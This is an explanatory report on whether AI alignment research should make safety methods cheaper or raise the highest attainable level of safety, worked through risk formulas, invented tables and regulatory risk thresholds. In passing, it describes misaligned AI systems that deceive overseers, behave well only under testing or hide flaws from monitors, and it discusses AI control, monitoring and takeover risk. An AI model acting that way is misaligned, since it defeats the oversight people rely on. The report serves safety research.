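# Raising the attainable safety ceiling versus making AI safety cheaper

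## What is a safety ceiling, and how does it differ from the price of safety?

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, can improve safety in two ways. It can make a known safety method cheaper, so that a developer gives up less money, computing power, time or usefulness for the same reduction in risk. It can also raise the attainable safety ceiling, which is the highest level of safety that known methods could reach, at a given level of AI capability, if a developer spent without limit. The difference starts to matter if alignment is very hard, because even unlimited spending on known methods might then leave an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, and making those methods cheaper would not change that.

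### Why safety costs something

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that support alignment work, defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with misalignment, counts a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that pass human checking even though it has the information to know they are wrong. The paper distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Ordinary testing can do a lot about mistakes, but a misaligned system is harder to deal with because it may work against the tests.

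The DeepMind plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, mainly by giving it better feedback. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access. Monitors need computing power and slow the work down, and access limits prevent the model from doing some tasks it could do well. Removing a dangerous ability from a model may spoil too many harmless uses, and Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had not found a reliable way to do it.

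Some safety work also improves performance. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers tends to solve more problems, and people can read and check the reasoning. But if models later come to work better by reasoning in a form that people cannot read, a developer who insists on readable reasoning will have to give up that performance gain.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of building and running an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance in that cost, as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

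The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, the tax is so large that alignment is functionally impossible. AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?* gives three forms this could take, in which the aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power, or be completely useless. People would then have to choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to both pages, the truth probably lies somewhere between the extremes.

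Christiano's contribution was to distinguish paying the tax from reducing it. Paying it includes persuading individual companies to bear the cost and, as the EA Forum entry on the subject adds, helping groups of companies coordinate to bear it together. In a summary under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah puts much policy work in this category. Reducing the tax is technical work. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align, or find ways to align the kinds that developers are using anyway, until developers will accept the remaining cost.

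Christiano's earlier Arbital essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, gives rough numbers for how far the tax must fall. He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task. He thinks society could probably cope if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably not if they were ten times less efficient. On that view, raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and going from 90% to 100% hardly matters. He makes an exception for a single project so far ahead that it has no close rivals. Such a project could use a very inefficient safe system, so raising efficiency from 0.001% to 10% would matter most.

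These are all statements about price. A tax is the difference in cost between an aligned system and an unaligned one, so it presupposes that somebody could build the aligned one for some sum. If nobody could, we can only call the tax infinite, and a developer still wouldn't know how safe the safest system that money can buy is. The safety ceiling states how safe that system is, for example whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in three.

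### The curve of safety against spending

On a graph of safety against spending, the attainable safety ceiling is the height at which the curve flattens. Safety here means the probability that no catastrophe follows, and spending means everything a developer gives up for safety, whether money, computing power, time or usefulness. The curve starts at the safety the developer would get with no spending. It climbs quickly while effective measures remain unused, then more slowly, and finally runs almost flat. The risk that remains after unlimited spending on known methods is called the risk floor, so a ceiling of 90% means a risk floor of 10%.

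A price cut and a higher ceiling change this line in different ways. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a system with no safety spending has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and every 10 units of spending halve the risk that the methods can remove. In the cheaper version, each halving takes only 5 units.

| Spending | Known methods | Same methods at half the price | Better methods at the original price |
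|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 82.5% | 79% |
| 20 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| 40 | 88.1% | 89.9% | 95.6% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 90% | 98% |

Halving the price squeezes the line to the left. Every level of safety now takes half the spending, so a developer who needed 20 units to reach 82.5% needs 10, but the line still flattens at 90%. Better methods stretch the line upwards, so that it flattens at 98%. If people would accept at most a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer using the better methods meets that standard at about 37 units, while one using the cheaper methods never does because their safety levels off at 90%. A developer with only 10 units to spend is still safer with the price cut, at 82.5% against 79%, but fails the 5% standard either way.

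Research projects can be roughly sorted along these lines. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest a chain of monitors in which a limited monitor that needs little computing power, such as a small classifier, checks everything an AI system does and sends suspicious cases to a slower, more reliable one. This uses much less computing power than running the reliable monitor on everything, but it catches nothing that the reliable monitor would have missed, so it lowers the price of safety without raising the ceiling.

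Some work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, could raise the safety ceiling. Some researchers hope to break a model down into all the concepts it uses and inspect each one for danger. A misaligned model may behave well whenever it is tested, so watching its behaviour more closely may never settle whether it is safe, however much is spent. A complete inspection of its concepts might settle the question. DeepMind researchers judged in 2025 that this was probably beyond the techniques of the time. If so, more funding for those techniques would not have made it possible, and raising the ceiling this way would require a new method.

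A high safety ceiling can come with a very high price, in which case raising the ceiling and lowering the price take separate work. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the small fraction of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If the safe agent costs 100 times as much and handles 0.1% of all actions, the whole system costs only about 10% more. Gooen concludes that research on systems with a safety tax of ten or a hundred times could be well worth doing. In the terms used here, that research would raise the ceiling if the new agents were safer than anything known methods can produce, and using them only for the dangerous tasks would then lower the price. Gooen acknowledges that the scheme fails if the danger is spread over too many tasks to isolate.

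### Known methods, and a given capability

The safety ceiling is defined by what unlimited spending on *known* methods could achieve. That spending can buy more monitors, longer testing, more careful training, and more hours of expert review, but it does not include paying researchers to discover new methods. Research money can change the shape of the curve, whereas safety spending moves a developer along the existing one. Any estimate of the ceiling therefore applies to a particular date, since new research can make it out of date.

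The definition also holds the system's capability fixed. Without that condition, the ceiling would always be perfect safety, since a developer can choose not to build the system. Capability restraint means slowing, stopping or declining to deploy AI in order to stay safe. Someone who exercises it accepts a weaker system, which has its own curve, rather than moving higher on the curve for a powerful one.

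The ceiling can therefore fall even if safety methods and their price stay the same. Shah and colleagues observe that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and gets harder as the gap widens. An engineer reviewing code written by a model of roughly their own ability will catch most of its flaws. The same engineer, with the same tools and any amount of time, may miss a flaw that a much stronger model has hidden.

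It is less clear whether this happens, or how fast. For very powerful systems, the DeepMind plan uses AI to help humans oversee other AI systems, and it expects monitoring in particular to benefit as AI improves. If the overseers improve as quickly as the systems they watch, the ceiling could hold steady. The plan also doesn't promise safety at every level of capability. It covers the abilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leaves anything more powerful for later.

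### Two earlier models

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes something close to a safety ceiling, but with the axes swapped. He places AI systems on a single scale of capability and marks two points on it for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system the developer is *able* to build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three things help: safety progress, better evaluation of risk, and capability restraint when the frontier is about to move beyond the range.

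The safety ceiling is how safe a system at a given capability level could be. Carlsmith starts from a standard of safety, which he says can be any fixed probability of failure, and asks how capable a system can be while still meeting it. If cost is not a constraint, the ceiling determines the answer to his question, because the safety range ends at the capability where the ceiling drops below the standard.

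Cost usually does matter, though, and Carlsmith combines two effects that the ceiling argument separates. He writes that progress on safety both extends the range and lowers the cost of staying safe within it, but he then works with a single factor. He wanted a simple overall model, and he lists what it means to be "able" to do something safely among the complications he leaves out. If "able" means able at any price, only a higher ceiling extends the safety range. Cheaper methods also extend it, up to the ceiling, if "able" means able at a price the developer would actually pay.

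Carlsmith also compares AI development to an expedition into a cave where toxic slime covers some of the ground, and safety progress to a heat-lamp that can melt the slime. We can extend the comparison to distinguish two kinds of improvement, making a lamp that burns half the fuel and making one hot enough to melt slime that no existing lamp can.

Redwood Research, an organisation that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, instead distinguishes mainly between improving safety technology and enlarging the safety budget. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a developer who must trade the safety of an AI deployment against its usefulness and who will give up only so much usefulness. One way to measure the sacrifice is as a slowdown, so a safety measure might be as bad for the developer as losing 20% of its speed.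 Better safety technology increases the safety gained from any given sacrifice of usefulness. Enlarging the safety budget increases safety by raising the amount of usefulness the developer is willing or able to give up.

This is close to Christiano's division between reducing the tax and paying it. Redwood's "better technology" includes both methods that lower the price of safety and methods that raise its ceiling. In the table above, the half-price methods and the better methods both give more safety than the known ones at 10, 20 and 40 units of spending, so both count as better technology and the model doesn't need to separate them. The difference appears only as the budget grows very large. Redwood's safety budget also covers more than spending in the sense used here. At its upper end, it includes refusing to train or deploy a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce, which is capability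 restraint. A large enough budget in Redwood's sense can therefore always buy safety, because it can cover the loss from not going ahead.

Redwood Research says the model suits a developer who is worried about the risks but in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It also suits a developer who will let safety-minded staff choose concessions up to a certain cost. It is a poor fit for a company under pressure from regulators or the public, who may define safety differently. Such a company will adopt whatever satisfies its critics, which may not include the measure that removes the most risk per unit of cost. Cheaper safety methods are therefore most useful when developers choose measures by how much risk they remove for their cost.

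### The argument

The case for raising the safety ceiling first starts from the possibility that alignment is very hard. Carlsmith, who finds this disturbingly plausible, complains that many approaches to alignment seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die." Research that only makes known methods cheaper is open to the same complaint, for a reason that can be explained in four steps.

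1. At a given level of AI capability, known methods have a limit: there is a level of safety that no amount of spending on them will exceed.
2. That limit lies below acceptable safety. In other words, the risk floor is higher than the acceptable risk.
3. A cut in the price of known methods reduces what a developer must spend to reach a given level of safety. It does not move the limit.
4. Therefore a cut in the price of known methods cannot, by itself, produce an acceptable outcome at that level of capability.

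The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because making safety cheaper only lets the developer reach the same levels of safety at a lower cost, and all of those levels were already too low.

The premise that making safety cheaper doesn't raise the ceiling is true by definition. Suppose a team tries to make a monitoring method more efficient, and the new version catches deceptions that the old one would have missed no matter how much was spent on it. The team has then raised the ceiling, even though its aim was efficiency. The same research can both raise the ceiling and save money, and the argument applies only to the savings.

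The claims that a limit exists and that it is too low are factual claims, which could be true at one level of capability and false at another. Whether the limit is too low also depends on the standard, and people's standards differ widely. The Redwood post predicts that AI companies will run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and says that governments which believed this would take drastic action. Known methods might meet a standard as loose as those companies' conduct would imply, but they might fall far short of an ordinary safety regulator's standard.

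In this argument, "acceptable" is a pass-fail threshold. In the invented example, halving the price of safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 17.5% for a developer with 10 units to spend. Both risks are above the acceptable level of 5%, so the reduction does not count as an improvement.

Capability restraint could let humanity avoid losing control of AI without raising the safety ceiling, though humanity would give up some of the main benefits of superintelligent systems. Carlsmith calls such a future "costly non-failure." People who conclude that only research which raises the ceiling can change the outcome are therefore assuming that developers will build systems at the dangerous level of capability in any case.

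## When does cheaper safety stop helping?

We can use a formula from the economics of catastrophic risk to state exactly when the risk floor is too high for cheaper safety methods to help, and when their price starts to matter again.

### The risk function

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Society faces the risk once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending along this curve:

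δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αx)

- x is the amount spent on safety, and δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe that remains.
- δ0 is the probability of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on safety.
- φ, the removable share, is the fraction of δ0 that unlimited spending could remove.
- α is the effect per unit of spending. A larger α means cheaper safety, because each unit removes more risk.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The term e^(−αx) equals one when x is zero and shrinks towards zero as x grows.

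The first term of the formula, (1 − φ)δ0, is the risk floor. The second term is the removable risk that remains. Each unit of spending removes the same fraction of that remaining risk. Effective spending, z, is α multiplied by x. At z = 1, 63% of the removable risk is gone, and at z = 4, 98% is.

The earlier invented example, in which every 10 units of spending halved the removable risk, uses this formula with δ0 = 40% and φ = 0.75. Halving the price doubled α, and the better methods raised φ to 0.95.

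Jones uses x for any spending that reduces the risk and treats φ as fixed, at one half in the main calculation. In this report, x covers only spending on known methods, so research can change φ as well as α.

Jones assumes the shape of this curve and does not estimate it from data. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a reason to expect a floor. Suppose a developer relies on ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. The chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

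Each extra safeguard divides the risk by ten if failures are independent, but achieves nothing if they are shared. The exponential term describes the independent case, in which the risk shrinks steadily with no floor. A φ between zero and one fits a mixture, in which some dangers would get past every known safeguard and the rest would get past all of them only by bad luck. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. Such a technique raises φ, while a more efficient version of a technique with the usual weaknesses raises only α.

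### The feasibility condition

Write δ* for the acceptable risk. However much a developer spends, e^(−αx) stays above zero, so the remaining risk stays slightly above the floor. A developer can therefore reach δ*, or get as close to it as it likes, only if the floor is no higher than δ*:

(1 − φ)δ0 ≤ δ*

α does not appear in this condition. If δ0 is 20% and δ* is 1%, known methods must be able to remove at least 95% of the risk. If they can remove only 90%, the floor is 2%, and a developer who got the methods for free would still fail. At exactly 95%, the developer can approach the standard but never quite meet it.

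The price comes in once the floor is below the acceptable risk. Setting δ(x) equal to δ* and solving for x gives the spending needed to meet the standard, where ln is the natural logarithm:

x* = (1/α)·ln[φδ0 / (δ* − (1 − φ)δ0)]

Doubling α halves this cost, but the cost also grows without limit as the gap between the floor and the acceptable risk closes. Methods that only just satisfy the feasibility condition may therefore still cost more than anyone will pay.

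Besides raising φ, a developer can satisfy the condition through capability restraint, which lowers δ0. If known methods can remove only half the risk, a weaker system whose δ0 is below 2% would still meet a 1% standard. Relaxing δ* can also make a system acceptable, but it doesn't make the system any safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that people can change the risk of disaster by how they build and govern AI, so AI development is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. The formula is compatible with this, since different choices would change δ0 and φ.

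### An example in which both changes are needed

As an invented example, suppose δ0 is 20% and the acceptable risk is 1%. Known methods can remove half of the risk (φ = 0.5), and the developer spends enough to reach z = 1. One research programme would make the methods four times cheaper, so the same spending would give z = 4. Another would raise φ to 0.97.

| Case | φ | z | Risk floor | Removable risk left | Total risk |
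|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Four times cheaper | 0.5 | 4 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Higher ceiling | 0.97 | 1 | 0.6% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Both changes | 0.97 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.36% | 0.96% |

Neither the price cut nor the higher ceiling meets the 1% standard alone, but the two together do. After the price cut alone, almost all the remaining risk is in the floor, which further price cuts cannot lower. If only the ceiling rises, the developer could remove almost all the remaining risk but hasn't paid to do so.

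A higher ceiling is therefore necessary in this example but not sufficient. Even perfect methods, with φ = 1, would leave a risk of 7.4% at z = 1. The fraction of the original risk that a developer removes is φ × (1 − e^(−z)), the removable share multiplied by the part of that share already removed. Cutting the risk from 20% to 1% requires this product to be at least 0.95, and since neither factor can exceed 1, each must also be at least 0.95. At z = 1 the second factor is only 0.63, so raising φ alone cannot reach the target.

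A developer can make up for the lack of cheaper methods by spending more. It could reach z = 4 with no new research by spending four times as much, if its budget and deadline allowed. But spending more on known methods never raises the ceiling, φ. The ceiling comes first in the sense that a low one blocks every developer, while a high price blocks only those that cannot or will not pay it.

Once the ceiling is high enough, whether the developer meets the standard depends on the price of safety. The same fourfold price cut removes 3.5 percentage points of risk at the old ceiling and 6.8 points at the new one. A higher ceiling also lowers the developer's bill, because the z needed to meet the standard falls from about 4.6 with φ at 0.96 to about 3.2 with φ at 0.99 and about 3.0 with perfect methods.

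The example assumes that the new methods cost no more to apply than the old ones. If they were four times as expensive, the same spending would give z = 0.25 and a risk of 15.7%, higher than the 13.7% the developer started with. The developer would do better to keep using the old methods until it could spend more or the new ones became cheaper.

Asteroid defence may be a case where the ceiling is high and the remaining question is how much to spend. In 2022 NASA's DART mission deflected an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was big enough to destroy a city. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) thinks a national science agency may eventually be almost certain to deflect any asteroid it detects several years before impact. That would put φ close to one for asteroids found in time. Chevalier considers the technology for reducing AI risk much worse and less well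 defined.

### Where the acceptable level comes from

The conclusions in the example depend on the 1% standard. If the acceptable risk were 11%, the price cut alone would be enough, since it brings the risk down to 10.2%. If the acceptable risk were one in 10,000, known methods would have to be able to remove 99.95% of the risk, and even both changes together would fall far short.

Other industries have very different standards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability varies between industries and countries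 by a factor of 100,000. These figures don't transfer directly to a single risk over a decade. Most regulators also seem to have copied their limits from one another rather than working them out from costs and benefits.

AI companies mostly don't state a δ*. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes a risk tolerance as a level of risk that developers commit not to exceed, and its 2025 survey of practice found no developer that had explicitly set one. Companies instead add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to automate a cyberattack from start to finish. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that these thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed one.

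The feasibility condition needs both a threshold for how bad an event must be and a limit on how probable it may be, but laws provide only the threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage.

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. With such a baseline, δ* in the formula rises whenever competitors accept more risk, so known methods can come to satisfy the feasibility condition without being improved.

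### When pass or fail is a fair description

When a regulator enforces a cap on risk, a model either passes or fails. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which a developer adds safeguards and reassesses the risk until it is acceptable, and otherwise halts deployment or recalls the model. If the lowest risk that safeguards can achieve is still above the cap, this procedure never ends in a release, and cheaper safeguards only reduce the cost of each failed round.

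The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes fairly close to this. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a company must define its risk tiers in advance and should release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable. But the company itself decides what level is acceptable. In the United States, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

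An enforced cap supports the ceiling argument in one way and weakens it in another. If a regulator keeps the system off the market, nobody is exposed to a risk of either 13.7% or 10.2%, so cheaper safety saves no lives, and only a higher ceiling would let people have the system. But in that case a low ceiling leads to what Carlsmith calls a costly non-failure, not to a catastrophe. If no cap stops developers and they release the system, people do face the risk, and cheaper safety reduces it by 3.5 percentage points. Somebody who believes both that a low ceiling leads to catastrophe and that cheaper safety is worthless therefore needs a different reason for treating risk as pass or fail.

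The usual reason is that a catastrophe would be irreversible. By itself this is not enough. If a loss is permanent, a smaller chance of it is more valuable, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Irreversibility supports a strict limit better when people run the same risk many times and one failure ends the series. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that every new generation of AI systems carries the total risk shown above, independently of the others. The chance of getting through without a catastrophe is then:

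| Case | 1 generation | 10 generations | 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 86% | 23% | 1% |
| Four times cheaper | 90% | 34% | 4% |
| Higher ceiling | 92% | 45% | 9% |
| Both changes | 99% | 91% | 75% |

Treating the outcome as pass or fail is a reasonable approximation over 30 generations, because three of the four cases almost certainly end in catastrophe and only the combination probably avoids it. It is a poor approximation over 10 generations, where making safety cheaper raises the chance of survival by 11 points, far more than it does in a single generation. The long series also assumes that methods never improve between generations, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong if people are doing any safety research.

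### When every point of risk counts

Jones's model has no threshold. It multiplies the value of the future by the probability of surviving, adds the value of consumption today, and finds the level of spending that maximizes the total. Cutting risk from 14% to 13% is therefore worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. The price cut in the example lowered risk by 3.5 percentage points, and that still counts in this model even though the developer failed the 1% standard. Raising the ceiling lowered risk by 5.9 points, but which improvement is worth more depends on their sizes, which were invented for the example.

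US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, which makes reducing the risk of death by one percentage point worth about $100,000 per person. Jones observes that this is more than annual US economic output per person. At that rate, the price cut would be worth about $350,000 to each person.

Chevalier questions whether society values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Her rough calculation from US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of what Jones's method would suggest. The low figure could mean that people mind extinction less than economists assume, or that they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Either way, it reduces the value of removing each point of risk, but not to zero.

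The graded view does not depend on giving enormous weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Such analysis can also produce its own acceptable level of risk, at which further reductions cost more than they are worth. That level may be surprisingly high. Jones reports an earlier result in which fairly large extinction risks were worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

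Many people who work on risk distrust this kind of calculation. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal argument for regulating AI, cites a European Commission statement that proportionate protection "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". It also invokes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which would justify regulating against worst cases even when nobody can assign them a probability.

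These are good reasons not to let a company release a dangerous system because its forecast profits outweigh its forecast harms. They don't show that a reduction in risk is worthless if it stops short of the limit. A principle designed for risks without probabilities can't be used to determine whether a 10% floor is above or below δ*.

A strict limit can still be a sensible rule for decisions even if harm increases gradually. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Setting the limit in advance makes this harder. But it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are already unreliable. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

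The combined case in the example has a risk of 0.96%, just under the 1% limit, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield a very broad range and no clear line. The EU code requires companies to leave a safety margin for errors in such estimates, and with almost any margin the combined case would fail too.

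When people are unsure where the limit should be, even a small reduction in risk can also make an acceptable outcome more likely. Suppose they agree that an outcome counts as failure above some level of risk, but know only that this level is between 0% and 20%, with every value equally likely. The price cut that lowers risk from 13.7% to 10.2% then raises the chance that the outcome is acceptable by about 17 percentage points.

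Many industries combine the two views by setting two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the limits, the company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues explain that this usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a risk is below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to reduce it further.

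If AI regulators adopted this scheme, they would rule out any system whose lowest attainable risk was above the upper limit, and cheaper methods would not help. Between the limits, a cheaper method could reduce risk directly, because developers might have to install a monitor that was too expensive to require before its price fell.

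## How does a lower ceiling change the value of each kind of progress?

If every point of risk counts, cheaper safety always does some good as long as somebody is spending on it. For a developer with a fixed budget, a lower ceiling makes a price cut less valuable but does not change the value of making one more percentage point of the risk removable. The comparison also depends on how much the developer already spends, because price cuts lose most of their value once spending has removed nearly all the risk it can.

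### With a fixed budget

Suppose research raises φ, the removable share, by a small amount while spending stays the same. A slice of the risk moves out of the floor and into the part that spending can remove. Current spending removes a fraction 1 − e^(−z) of that part, so for each unit of φ gained, risk falls by

δ0(1 − e^(−z))

Now suppose research makes the methods slightly cheaper. Effective spending, z, rises in the same proportion as α. The removable risk still left is φδ0·e^(−z), and each small step in z takes away that fraction of it. For a small proportional rise in α, risk therefore falls by that proportion multiplied by

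φδ0·z·e^(−z)

Only the second formula includes the removable share. The table shows the effect with invented numbers (δ0 = 20%, z = 1) and gives the gains in percentage points of risk.

| φ | Gain from adding 0.01 to φ | Gain from raising α by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.007 |

An extra point of φ is worth about twice as much as a 1% rise in α when known methods can remove 90% of the risk, and about 17 times as much when they can remove only 10%.

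It may be unfair to compare the two kinds of progress in this way, because adding 0.01 to φ is a much bigger proportional step from 0.1 than from 0.9. If research raises φ and α by the same percentage, the gain from the higher φ is larger by a factor of

(e^z − 1)/z

φ has dropped out, since a low ceiling now shrinks both gains equally. The factor is 1.05 at z = 0.1, 1.7 at z = 1, 6.4 at z = 3 and about 13 at z = 4. A developer that has spent heavily has little removable risk left for a price cut to work on. One that has spent almost nothing gets about the same from either kind of progress, however low the ceiling is.

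Researchers might also think of progress as eliminating some of the dangers that no known method can stop. If one project removes 1% of the risk floor and another raises α by 1%, their relative value again depends heavily on the ceiling. At z = 1, raising α is worth about five times as much as lowering the floor when φ is 0.9, while lowering the floor is worth about 15 times as much as raising α when φ is 0.1. Which comparison is right depends on what a month of research achieves, and the risk function doesn't include that information.

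The largest possible gain from each kind of progress depends on φ. With φ at 0.1, δ0 at 20% and z at 1, making every known method free would remove 0.7 percentage points of risk, while perfect methods at the old price would remove 11.4. If φ is 0.9 instead, free methods would remove 6.6 points and perfect ones 1.3.

The two kinds of progress are also complements (each makes the other more valuable) because φ is multiplied by 1 − e^(−z). A price cut that takes z from 1 to 4 raises the value of each extra point of φ by 55%, from 0.126 to 0.196 percentage points. Raising φ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes a given price cut nine times as valuable.

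But repeated price cuts have diminishing returns. With φ at 0.5 and z starting at 1, the first doubling of α removes 2.3 points of risk, the second 1.2 and the third 0.2. Each extra point of φ, by contrast, removes as much risk as the one before it, until φ can rise no further.

### When the decision-maker chooses how much to spend

Real budgets respond to what safety costs and what it can achieve. Suppose a single decision-maker, with no competitors to worry about, chooses the amount x to spend. Spending costs x, a catastrophe would cost V in the same units, and the decision-maker minimizes the expected total:

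x + V·δ(x)

It is worth spending more as long as an extra unit reduces the expected loss by more than one unit. An extra unit removes αφδ0·e^(−αx) of risk, so the best spending satisfies αVφδ0·e^(−αx) = 1. Rearranging gives a removable risk of 1/(αV), and the total risk at the optimum is

(1 − φ)δ0 + 1/(αV)

The first term is the risk floor, and the second is the risk the decision-maker could remove but finds too expensive to. Making safety cheaper shrinks only the second term. Caring more about catastrophe, which raises V, also affects only that term.

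Suppose, for illustration, that δ0 is 20%, one unit of money buys a z of 1 at today's prices, and a catastrophe costs 100 units.

| Case | Best spending | Risk floor | Removable risk left | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods, φ = 0.5 | 2.30 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Half price | 1.50 | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Higher ceiling, φ = 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.6% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Both changes | 1.83 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

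Halving the price lowers risk by only half a percentage point, partly because the decision-maker responds by spending 35% less. About 60% of the benefit is saved money and the rest is lower risk. Raising the ceiling makes more of the risk removable, so the decision-maker spends 29% more to bring the removable part back down to 1%.

Cheaper methods can raise or lower the best safety budget. The best spending is ln(αVφδ0)/α, which rises with α while z is below 1 and falls once z is above 1. A buyer who bought very little safety because it was expensive will buy more when the price falls, and may spend more in total.

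*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result from the economics of computer security to controls on AI agents. It reports that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss it protects against. The risk function used here gives the same limit, but only for the part of the loss that spending can prevent, so the limit as a share of the whole expected loss is 37% multiplied by φ. If known methods can remove only a tenth of the risk, it is never worth spending more than 3.7% of the expected loss on them, however large that loss is.

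### When the best spending is zero

If αVφδ0 is 1 or less, even the first unit of spending costs at least as much as it saves, so it is best to spend nothing. In the last example, this happens when φ is 0.05 or lower. A decision-maker who believes that known methods can remove only 4% of the risk will spend nothing on them and accept the full 20% risk.

When the ceiling φ is only 0.04, making safety slightly cheaper has no effect on risk. For example, a 20% rise in α still leaves the best level of spending at zero. Doubling α makes some spending worthwhile, but it lowers total risk only from 20% to 19.7%, and even free methods could not bring it below 19.2%.

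A small rise in the ceiling, such as from a φ of 0.04 to 0.05, also changes nothing, because nobody is paying for the methods that the research improved. In this region, ceiling research is better than price cuts only if it raises φ by a large amount. Raising φ to 0.5 would cut the risk to 11%, which no price cut could do.

The condition depends on φ times δ0, so a low ceiling alone does not justify giving up. If catastrophe were 90% likely without safety spending, known methods that could remove 4% of that risk would lower it by up to 3.6 percentage points. In the example, that would be worth paying for, even though the remaining risk would be over 87%.

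"Giving up" here means spending nothing on known methods while somebody builds the system anyway. A decision-maker who can stop the project could also choose not to build it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world that develops AI able to do all human work with one that does not. They ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept for faster growth. With economic growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%, a 3% discount rate and fairly high aversion to risk, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. If the risk floor is above that, the planner prefers not to build, however cheap safety is.

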